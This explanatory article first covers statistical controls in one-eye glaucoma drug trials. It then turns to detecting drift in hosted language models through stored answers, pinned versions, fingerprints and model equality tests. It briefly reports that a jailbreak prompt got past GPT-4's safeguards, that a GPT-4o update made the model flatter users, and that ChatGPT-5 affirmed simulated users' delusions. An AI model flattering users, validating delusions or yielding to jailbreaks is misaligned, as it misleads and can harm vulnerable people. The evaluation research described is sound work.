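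The correlation with this measure was 0.40 for the treated eye's raw change and 0.41 for the change after subtraction. The formula predicts practically no difference if r is close to 1/2 and the untreated eye's change is otherwise unrelated to the drug's effect. Each method accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in the better measure, and Bhorade and colleagues considered both inadequate.

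A doctor could reduce the noise by subtracting only part of the untreated eye's change. If the doctor subtracts a fraction r of it, the error variance is s²(1 − r²), which is never more than s². At r = 1/2, subtracting the whole change leaves the variance at s², while subtracting half of it reduces the variance by a quarter. But the doctor has to know r for patients like this one.

Realini proposes taking several readings before treatment and several during it. Averaging three of each reduces the error variance to a third of s² if the fluctuations at different visits are independent. For a single subtraction to do as well, r would have to be about 0.83. However, the extra visits take time and money, and they delay the decision, which is the problem the one-eye trial was supposed to solve.

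Subtraction also removes errors that are the same in both eyes of every patient, a benefit the variance formula leaves out. Suppose a clinic's instrument reads 2 mmHg too low at every patient's second visit. Every treated eye will seem to have improved by an extra 2 mmHg. Subtracting the untreated eye's change removes all of this error, even if the two eyes' other fluctuations are unrelated. In a study of many patients, this can justify some added noise, because a larger sample reduces the noise but not the shared error.

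### Crossover and the fellow-eye effect

In 1977 Zimmerman and Kaufman put timolol, a beta-blocker, in one eye of each of 30 glaucoma patients. Five hours later, eye pressure had fallen in the untreated eye as well as the treated one. Later research, summarised by Chaudhary, showed that the drug reaches the other eye through the bloodstream, which it may enter through the lining of the tear ducts and nose. Among 817 people who used beta-blockers in the Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study, pressure fell by an average of 5.9 mmHg in the treated eye and 1.5 mmHg in the untreated one.

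If a drug lowers the pressure in the treated eye by e and in the other eye by a fraction c of that amount, subtraction gives

e − ce = (1 − c)e.

For these beta-blockers, c is about 1.5/5.9, or 0.25, so the trial shows only about three-quarters of the true effect. Suppose a doctor wants a fall of at least 15%, and a beta-blocker lowers a patient's pressure by 4.5 mmHg from 24 mmHg, or 19%. The trial will show a fall of about 3.4 mmHg, or 14%, so the doctor may stop a drug that works.

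Crossover also makes it harder for subtraction to improve precision, because it shrinks the measured effect without reducing the noise. Subtraction improves the ratio of effect to noise only if

r > 1 − (1 − c)²/2.

With no crossover the threshold is 1/2, as before. With c at 0.25 it rises to about 0.72.

Prostaglandins seem to cause much less crossover. Ophthalmology Times' *Monocular treatment trial for glaucoma might not be valid* (2007) describes a debate in which Realini himself considered crossover unlikely with them, although mivision mentions a small study in which they tended to lower pressure in the untreated eye. Crossover is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor correlation in Realini's 2004 study, because the correlation was only 0.16 even among patients using latanoprost, a prostaglandin.

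Abu Serhan (2026) argues in *The Fellow Eye Is Never Just a Bystander* that effects on the untreated eye are common enough to change how researchers design trials. Besides beta-blockers, he cites injections that block VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow and leak. The untreated eye sometimes improves after doctors inject the other eye, and studies of how the drugs spread show that they lower VEGF in the blood. In sympathetic ophthalmia, a rare condition, an injury to one eye sets off inflammation in both.

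Some of Abu Serhan's examples may instead support using the fellow eye as a control. He observes that a patient's second eye often heals after surgery much as the first did. If that is because the eyes share the same biology, the fellow eye is a better control, whereas a drug that travels between the eyes makes it a worse one. He accepts that treating one eye doesn't always affect the other, and that some apparent effects may come from closer monitoring or from patients taking their medicine more reliably. His article is an opinion piece and gives no estimate of how large or frequent the effects are.

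### Regression to the mean

Doctors start treatment when the pressure in an eye looks too high. Some of those readings are high partly by chance, so the next reading tends to be lower even without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose untreated patients average 20 mmHg, and the correlation between one visit and the next is 0.62, as in the Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study. A patient who measures 25 mmHg today can expect a reading of about 23.1 mmHg (20 + 0.62 × 5) at the next visit. An eye drop with no effect would therefore seem to have lowered the pressure by about 2 mmHg.

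Subtraction removes this error only if it is equal in both eyes. Doctors usually treat the eye with the higher pressure, which is more likely to have been high by chance. Its pressure will then tend to fall further than the other eye's, and the difference will look like an effect of the drug. This bias makes a drug look better than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of crossover.

Regression to the mean can also look like crossover. Aghayeva, Chronopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-eye relationship of intraocular pressure change after unilateral trabeculectomy*, followed 187 patients after an operation that drains fluid from one eye. A week later, pressure in the unoperated eye had also fallen, by a median of 3 mmHg. The fall was larger in unoperated eyes that had started with higher pressure. After adjusting for that starting pressure, the researchers found no clear link between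 the size of the fall in the operated eye and the fall in the other. If the operation had lowered pressure in both eyes, larger falls in one should have gone with larger falls in the other. The pattern looks more like regression to the mean, although the study had no comparison group of patients without surgery to confirm this.

### Both eyes fall from 25 to 20

*Interpretation of uniocular and binocular trials of glaucoma medications* (Leffler and Amini, 2007) uses one imaginary patient to show how much the result of a trial depends on its assumptions. The patient has a pressure of 25 mmHg in both eyes and puts a drop in one eye. At the next visit, both eyes measure 20 mmHg. The table gives four possible explanations. The figures in the last two rows are invented to show two ways regression to the mean could produce the same readings.

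| Explanation | Untreated eye's fall of 5 mmHg | Treated eye's fall of 5 mmHg | True effect of the drug on the treated eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fluctuation | All fluctuation | All fluctuation | 0 |
| Full crossover | All from the drug | All from the drug | 5 mmHg |
| Equal regression to the mean | All regression | All regression | 0 |
| Unequal regression to the mean | All regression | 2 regression, 3 from the drug | 3 mmHg |

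Subtraction gives zero in every row. Clinicians who follow the classic teaching assume shared fluctuation and conclude that the drug doesn't work. With full crossover, the drug has in effect treated both eyes, and the right estimate is the average of the two changes, 5 mmHg. Leffler and Amini say that no available drop has so strong a crossover. A weaker crossover can't explain the readings by itself, because subtraction leaves (1 − c)e, which is zero only if c is 1 or the drug has no effect.

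In the rows for regression to the mean, the answer depends on each eye's usual pressure. If both eyes usually measure 20 mmHg, they have returned to normal. If the untreated eye usually measures 20 and the treated eye 23, the drug has lowered the treated eye's pressure to 3 mmHg below its usual level. The doctor can't distinguish these cases from two readings of 25 and needs more readings from before treatment.

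Leffler and Amini then tested the teaching on the records of 168 one-eye trials in 154 patients at a Virginia clinic. They used each eye's pressure before, during and after the trial. If subtraction is correct, the best prediction of the treated eye's later pressure on the drug is

baseline + (change in treated eye − change in untreated eye).

Each additional 1 mmHg of change in the untreated eye should therefore move the prediction by 1 mmHg in the opposite direction, a coefficient of −1. The estimated coefficient was 0.04 for the treated eye and 0.07 for the second eye's later pressure on treatment. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

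For the patient whose eyes both fell from 25 to 20 mmHg, the teaching predicts that the treated eye will return to 25, but the equation that Leffler and Amini fitted to their data predicts about 18. This prediction is below 20 because most treated eyes at the clinic had lower pressures, averaging 16 mmHg at follow-up.

The coefficient may be near zero because the two eyes' fluctuations were almost unrelated, or because shared fluctuation, which pushes it towards −1, offset crossover, which pushes it towards +1/2. The sample may also have influenced the result. Doctors at the clinic normally used subtraction to judge whether a drug worked, and the study included only patients who stayed on it. Patients whose eyes had changed by the same amount may therefore have been more likely to stop the drug and drop out of the data. The study is good evidence against routinely subtracting the full change,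 but it can't show that the untreated eye never carries useful information.

### The case for keeping the trial

Chaudhary and his colleagues at Yale seemed to have found that subtraction makes the first eye's response a better predictor of the second eye's. In 55 patients, the raw responses of the two eyes had a correlation of only 0.095. After they subtracted the other eye's change from each response, the correlation rose to 0.404.

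Lee and colleagues explain why much of that improvement could be an artefact. Call the first-treated eye B and the other A, and number the visits 1 (before treatment), 2 (drop in B only) and 3 (drops in both). The two adjusted responses are

(B₂ − B₁) − (A₂ − A₁) and (A₃ − A₂) − (B₃ − B₂).

Both responses contain B₂ − A₂, the gap between the eyes at the second visit. If that gap is unusually large or small by chance, both responses shift in the same direction. If the drug has exactly the same effect on everyone and the gap varies randomly from visit to visit, the expected correlation is 0.5. Chance alone could therefore have produced the correlation of 0.404.

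Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting the pressure after the trial with a regression similar to Leffler and Amini's. They also tried to make the assumptions true. They gave latanoprost to patients with normal-tension glaucoma, in which the optic nerve is damaged although the pressure is in the normal range. The pressures in the two eyes had to be within 2 mmHg of each other at four times of day, and every visit had to be at the same hour. Under these conditions, the adjusted change predicted later pressure better than the raw change in both the first eye and the second.

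Only 31 of the 74 patients completed the study on those terms. Seventeen came at the wrong time or on the wrong day, eight missed more than a quarter of their doses, and two put the drops in the wrong eye or in both. The researchers also excluded seven whose pressure had not fallen enough, so the study can't show how well the one-eye trial identifies drugs that don't work. In a 2009 prospective study, which Lee and colleagues summarise, Realini found that neither the raw nor the adjusted change in the first eye predicted the long-term change in the second.

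Theodore Krupin and John Yang, replying to Realini in Glaucoma Today, defend a more modest use of the trial. They mainly want to know whether the drug works in the treated eye, and they don't assume that the other eye will respond the same way. They accept that fluctuations are asymmetric at one visit in six and that beta-blockers cross over, but they think a doctor can allow for both and take several readings during treatment. Bruce Shields of Yale, who argued for the trial in the Ophthalmology Times debate, added that starting the drug in both eyes doesn't remove asymmetric fluctuations and only makes it harder for the doctor to see what the drug does.

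Leffler and Amini's data give some support for keeping the one-eye trial without the subtraction. In 70 cases they could compare a one-eye trial with a later visit when the patient was using the drop in both eyes. The two predicted the first eye's later pressure about equally well, accounting for 56% and 57% of the variation. A one-eye trial also exposes the patient to half the dose, and an allergy is easier to recognise when only one eye turns red. Treating both eyes at once, however, protects the second eye sooner and may save a visit.

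Singh and Shrivastava (2011), in *Medical management of glaucoma*, thought most practitioners probably no longer began treatment with a one-eye trial. They considered the trial more useful when a doctor stops a drug or adds a second or third one, because responses to additional drugs vary more between patients. Some clinics still start with a one-eye trial. *Five-Year Outcomes of Omidenepag Isopropyl Monotherapy for Untreated Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma* follows patients in Kobe, Japan, who began treatment this way between 2018 and 2020.

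### The fellow eye in place of a control group

Researchers testing a new treatment usually need a control group. When they treat only one eye, they can use the patient's other eye, called the fellow eye, as the control instead of other patients. Nagano, Kanemori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Validity of the Fellow Eye as an Internal Control*, examined whether this is reasonable for myopic chorioretinal atrophy, a complication of severe short-sightedness in which tissue at the back of the eye dies in patches that grow over the years. The group is testing a transplant of cell sheets into one eye and using the other as the control.

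Nagano and colleagues measured the patches in both eyes of eight patients who had photographs from two or three dates, and estimated how fast the damage in each eye had grown. Growth rates differed less between a patient's two eyes than between patients. The paper gives the square root of the ratio of these variances as 0.34. However, its figures for the variances, 0.0034 between eyes and 0.0100 between patients, give a ratio of 0.34 and a square root of 0.58. The same figures imply a correlation of about 0.49 between the two eyes' growth rates, and those from a simpler model they also fitted imply about 0.33.

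The patches grow without treatment, so researchers can't judge a transplant from the treated eye alone. If they compare the treated eye with another patient's eye, the difference in growth rates has variance 2σ², where σ² is the variance across eyes. If they compare it with the same patient's other eye, the variance is 2σ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two eyes. This is smaller whenever r is above zero, and at r = 0.49 it is roughly half. In a one-eye drug trial, a correlation below 1/2 would be a reason not to subtract, because the alternative there is to use the treated eye alone.

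The estimate of r is very uncertain because it comes from only eight patients. A patient's two eyes can still differ greatly. In one patient, the damage grew about three times as fast in the left eye as in the right, although neither eye had received the transplant. Early trials also usually treat the eye with poorer sight, so the treated and control eyes may differ from the start. The study can't show whether a transplant in one eye would affect the other, a possibility that Abu Serhan wants trial designers to consider.

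## Hosted models compared with their own earlier answers

In a one-eye drug trial, the doctor measures the treated and untreated eyes on the same day. People who test a commercial language model from outside the company seldom have a second copy to measure. They send questions through the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets their software communicate with the provider's computers, and often can compare the replies only with earlier ones.

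Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models from OpenAI that then powered ChatGPT. They chose eight tasks and kept random variation small by setting the temperature to 0.1. The table gives GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks. (A number is "happy" if squaring its digits and adding them up, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

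| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers in a range: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey: gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems: code passed the tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several look-ups: exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
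| US medical exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on prime numbers, for example, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

To see how much of the change was due to chance, the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, which has 1,506 multiple-choice questions. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while answers differed between the two versions on 27%. Kaplan calls these reruns the closest published counterpart of a null test.

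The reruns give a rough upper limit on how much of the disagreement between versions could be due to chance. A version departs from its usual answer no more often than two of its runs disagree. If both versions had the same usual answers, they would disagree on at most 2.8% + 7.0% = 9.8% of the questions. They disagreed on 27%, so GPT-3.5's usual answer must have changed on at least 17%. These rates come from one model on one survey, so they don't show how much GPT-4's answers varied by chance on the other tasks.

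### Lost ability or changed habits

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any ability, although many people took the results above to mean that it had got worse. Their AI Snake Oil article, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguishes what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their abilities in pre-training, which takes months and is expensive. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and strongly affects behaviour. An update can therefore change a model's behaviour without changing its abilities, and users may only need to reword their prompts slightly.

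Chen and colleagues' own data support much of this objection. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the testing website couldn't run it with the marks in place, so fewer programs worked as delivered than in March. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones.

The fall in mathematics also reflects a change in how GPT-4 answered. The prompts asked it to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. In March it did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters. In June its answers averaged 4 characters, and it called nearly every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so calling them all composite scores about 50% regardless of the model's ability.

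The researchers also asked the questions without requesting steps. GPT-4's accuracy on primes then fell from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, a much smaller drop, and its accuracy on happy numbers rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the June version's failure to write out its reasoning. These figures don't show whether a different prompt would have made it write out its reasoning.

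One apparent gain, GPT-4's rise from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that need several look-ups, may have a similar cause. The March version found the right answer to at least one of these questions, but wrote it in a format that the surrounding software couldn't read. Better formatting may therefore account for as much of the rise as better research.

The objection defeats the claim that GPT-4 had become less able, but changes in habit and format are still behavioural drift. A company whose software runs the model's code automatically would have seen four programs in five stop working. Some of the changes also went beyond format. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to survey questions, and a well-known prompt for getting round GPT-4's safeguards drew direct answers to 78% of sensitive questions in March but 31% in June. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that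 it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Comparing only overall scores can also miss much of a change. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by only 4.2 percentage points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of the new answers corrected old mistakes, and others were new mistakes. An evaluator who had kept the March score but not the answers would have seen only the small drop in accuracy.

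### Why stored answers are a weaker standard

OpenAI still offered both versions when Chen and colleagues did their work, an advantage later evaluators often lack. They published their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone can use the March answers as a historical baseline. With only those files, an evaluator could still strip the formatting marks from the old code and test it again. But finding out how the March version handles prime numbers without the request for steps requires running that version, unless someone tested this at the time. Evaluators also need the old version to investigate concerns that arise later. If a new trick for getting round a model's safeguards appears in the autumn, they can't tell from answers stored in the spring whether the spring version would have resisted it.

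Old results also carry the conditions of the day on which someone collected them. Suppose that a model's score is the sum of its own tendency m, the leaning of the judge j, and the effect of the test conditions c. The difference between an old score and a new one is then

(m₁ − m₀) + (j₁ − j₀) + (c₁ − c₀).

Only the first term is drift in the model. An evaluator who has kept the old answers, and not just the scores, can remove the second term by having today's judge score those answers. Removing the third as well requires running the old model again today, under the same conditions as the new one.

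*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a judge that seems to have changed. The experiment used GPT-4o, under a model name that includes a date, to evaluate AI agents that adapt themselves. In May 2026, the effect under study, which the paper calls coupling, averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, with the same procedure and model name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs.

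The paper concludes that a silent update to GPT-4o is the only plausible explanation. An exact zero every time might also mean that the evaluator's replies no longer fitted the format the software required, as happened with GPT-4's code in 2023. Either way, someone comparing the June results with stored ones from May could easily have concluded that the agents had changed.

Test conditions can have a similar effect. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same items day after day. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, by an extra 0.08 to 0.20 points for presidential actions. One more day of news can hardly change a judgment of something a president did months or years ago. The paper attributes the extra difference mainly to the order of the items,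 which changed from day to day. A frozen copy given the items in each day's order would probably have shifted too, and subtracting its shift would have removed at least part of the effect.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared new results with stored ones to see whether a chatbot's response to delusional users had changed. Another language model played a trusting user, easily drawn into conspiracy theories or grand delusions, and talked to the chatbot for 20 turns. GPT-5 scored the chatbot for positive behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, and negative behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

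The stored results came from Spiral-Bench, a public test of the same kind, which had been run on ChatGPT-5 shortly after the model's launch in August 2025. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of the test's 30 conversation openings, using the same model name. The model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but more positive than negative in October.

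They also repeated the test on GPT-4o, whose scores were roughly the same in both months. This makes GPT-4o a partial control, although the paper doesn't present it as one. If the judge had become more lenient, or the simulated user less suggestible, GPT-4o's scores would probably have changed too. GPT-4o is a different model, so it isn't a matched control and might respond differently to the same change in the simulated user. Still, its steady scores make a real change in ChatGPT-5 the most likely explanation.

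The team tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that the provider can point to a newer version of the model. OpenAI says it leads to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the change broke no promise. By October, the team could no longer use that name to question the August version. They could establish that the behaviour had reversed, but not which update had reversed it.

### Whether a pinned version supplies the missing control

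A pinned version avoids the problem of a moving alias because its name should always refer to the same weights. An evaluator could ask it new questions months later, much as if it were a frozen copy. However, the provider can still change other parts of the served model.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) looked for signs of such changes at OpenAI. Some of the company's API responses include a system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that handled the request. From March to May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, using one account, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable).

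| Model name | Kind of name | Different codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Pinned | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Pinned | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Pinned | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Pinned | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the most stable pinned name returned 37 different codes. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names reliably leads to a single configuration.

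The codes do seem to carry information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version, which it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation. The May and November 2024 versions shared no codes with any other name. But OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what a code means, and the survey counted codes without comparing the content of the answers. A new code might reflect only a different group of machines. The survey is good evidence that the serving system varies under a pinned name, but it doesn't show that users get different behaviour.

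Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did measure behaviour. The study puts moral dilemmas to language models in many equivalent forms, to separate a model's moral view from the effects of wording and layout. Huang repeated some of the questions on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 about seven weeks apart, in June and August, under a name that Anthropic says is fixed. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, two measures behaved very differently:

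- The effect of the order in which the options appeared roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091.
- The effect of reversing the question, from whether the model approves to whether it opposes, was −0.273 both times.

Because one measure held steady, some innocent explanations are less likely. A general fault in the scoring, for example, would probably have affected both measures. An evaluator who tracked only the steady measure could have missed the drift. The halving in the other measure rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is uncertain, but two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%.

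At the low reasoning setting, the model also went from an average of 279 characters of reasoning to none over the same period, and it began to refuse two dilemmas about animals that it had previously answered. For comparison, Huang repeated identical prompts on two other Claude models two to four weeks apart and got the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time.

In documentation quoted by Huang, Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing model name. It also warns that the serving layer, including request routing, safety classifiers and sampling, can change and cause "minor differences". Huang's results are consistent with unchanged weights in a changed serving system. To separate the effects of the weights from those of the serving system, someone would have to run the June weights in both the June and August systems, which outsiders can't do.

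*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeats a fairness audit of a pinned model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The audit measures how a founder's name and university, among other things, affect the model's answers. The prompts are identical on both dates, so a change can't come from the wording. But because the researchers can't see what the provider runs under that name, they treat any difference as a change in what the name returned, not as a change in the model. They also repeat part of the audit to see how much the results change within five weeks, which gives them a baseline for judging changes over the longer gap.

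A pinned version can therefore serve as a control in a same-day comparison with a newer version, where changes in the shared serving system may cancel out. But it can't serve as its own control when the question is whether it has changed since the spring, so the evaluator has to compare today's answers with stored ones.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need such comparisons less if providers announced every change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how far nine providers do so, scoring them on their public documents and on what their APIs reveal. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see, without public disclosure. One well-known unannounced change was the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

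| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model names | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| A documented name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list showing which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A way to check that the served model is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

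Release notes cover new models and prices better than changes to existing ones. Only three or four of the nine providers (the paper gives both counts) document changes in behaviour version by version. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Google states that its automatically updated names lead to the latest stable model. Anthropic comes closest to linking its safety reports to fixed versions, because it names the version it evaluated.

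Pinned names also give little information about the chatbots that most people use, because none of the seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is using. The API and the chatbot can behave very differently. In Kirgis and colleagues' October tests, human graders gave GPT-4o a score of 12.7 for negative behaviour through the API and 7.4 in the ChatGPT interface, although OpenAI offered that API name as a way to test the chatbot's model. A pinned API version may therefore be a poor control for the public chatbot.

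One person scored the providers, and a colleague then checked the evidence. The survey measures disclosure, so a low score means that outsiders would have trouble finding out if a provider changed its models in secret, not that the provider does so. Six of the nine providers also have contract terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly restrict it, which can add to the difficulty.

### When the old version disappears

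Pinned versions don't last indefinitely. The first round of *Auditing a Moving Target* covered four models, and by the second round only one was still available under the same name. For the other three, the first-round answers are the only baseline left.

Sometimes another company keeps offering a model after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. Another developer, Cohere, retired one of its models about eleven months before Bedrock was due to.

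These surviving copies let outsiders ask an old model new questions, but they may not match the version the developer used to run. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't. Hosts can also run the same weights at different numerical precision, which can affect the answers. Only one of the seven hosting companies in Abraham and Bucknall's survey publishes the precision it uses for each model.

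In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. Its staff could use these frozen copies to check whether a later model has drifted. But the commitment doesn't give outside evaluators access to the weights, and they can't use a retired model as a control if only Anthropic can run it.

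Replicate, one of the hosting companies in the survey, comes closer to what outsiders need because it lets customers keep using old versions of a model. Customers call each version by its hash, a code calculated from the version's contents. An evaluator who wrote down the hash in the spring can return in the autumn, confirm that the version is identical, and ask it new questions.

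## Testing a served model against a reference copy of its weights

Even with a pinned version, an outsider has to trust the provider to run the right weights. But some developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Because large models need expensive equipment, many customers pay another company to run them. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the model name such a company advertises is only a claim. An evaluator who has downloaded the weights can check the claim by asking the service and their own copy the same questions on the same day. Of the comparisons open to outsiders, this is the closest to examining both of a patient's eyes at one visit.

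The company may have changed the model to save money or add features. It can quantise the weights (store them with fewer digits) or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. Such changes alter how often the model gives each possible answer, so the evaluator has to judge whether two sets of answers came from the same distribution.

### Comparing two sets of answers

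Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, give a statistical test for this:

1. Choose the prompts. Their main experiments use 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model has to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from the reference copy, or 250 from each side. The answers are up to 50 tokens long. (Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time.)
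3. Score the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. Statisticians call a scoring rule of this kind a string kernel.
4. Combine the scores into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. Find out how often chance alone would produce an MMD that large.

Let R be the average similarity between two answers from the reference copy, S the average between two answers from the service, and C the average between one answer from each. Then

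MMD = R + S − 2C.

If the service and the reference copy draw from the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from chance and the MMD is close to zero. If the service answers differently, C tends to be lower and the MMD rises.

Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on", each word is one token, and each side gives three answers.

| Reference copy | Service |
|---|---|
| the old mat | a small chair |
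| the red mat | a red chair |
| the old rug | a small mat |

"The old mat" and "the red mat" match in two positions. The three pairs of reference answers have 2, 2 and 1 matches, so R is 5/3, and S is also 5/3. The nine pairs with one answer from each side have three matches in total, so C is 1/3. The MMD is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2/3, or about 2.67.

A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 2.67 is surprising. The evaluator mixes the six answers, divides them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways, and calculates the MMD each time. The true division gives the highest value, and the next highest is 0.44. If the two sides were the same, the true division would give the highest value one time in ten, so the p-value is 0.1.

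With three answers on each side, the p-value can't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. With four on each side, the answers can be divided 35 ways, so the p-value can be as low as 0.03. With hundreds of answers, there are too many divisions to try them all, so evaluators try a random selection. In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues instead ran a null test, drawing many pairs of samples from the reference copy alone.

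Counting matches position by position can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" and "no, unsafe" equally often, while another answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Both models use each word at the same rate in each position, so the expected MMD is zero, although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because stricter kernels need many more answers to detect the changes that companies commonly make.

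### How much the test detects

A test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is a real difference. With about ten answers per prompt, the median power across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking was 77.4%. An earlier version of the paper, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), shows how much the power varies between models. The table gives the share of tests that raised an alarm.

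| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the test flagged 8-bit weights hardly more often than unchanged weights. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a company hasn't quantised this model to 8 bits, but good evidence that it hasn't quantised it to 4 bits.

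The test also detects fine-tuning, even when the training data and the test prompts cover different subjects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on Wikipedia snippets. The test raised an alarm more than half the time after only one pass through the examples.

They then tested 31 services, from nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Perplexity failed on all four of its models, Amazon on three of four, Groq on two of four, Fireworks on one of four and Replicate on one of two. Every service from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

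Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But a large MMD doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two versions of a model accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

A service can also fail the test because the evaluator has set up the reference copy incorrectly. Chat models receive each question inside a template of standard text, and the usual template for Llama 3.1 included the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed that the services counted fewer tokens per prompt than this template would produce. The older Llama 3 template matched the count, so they switched to it. Without the switch, some of the differences they found might have come from the template.

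### Why identical weights can give different answers

Even with the same weights and template, the service and the reference copy can give different answers, because computers round numbers. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

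Services save time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the model adds numbers, and the result can then differ slightly because of rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason nearly all services give varying answers even at a temperature of 0, when the model always chooses the most probable token. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which a customer can't see or control.

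To measure the effect, the company asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company used software that keeps the order of additions fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

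The fixed order slows the model. In one speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely available program for running models. Evaluators can turn this option on for their own copy, but not for another company's service.

Hardware and numerical precision can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same weights at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's answers diverged at some point on over 90% of a set of maths problems. With 32-bit numbers, they diverged on only 2.2%.

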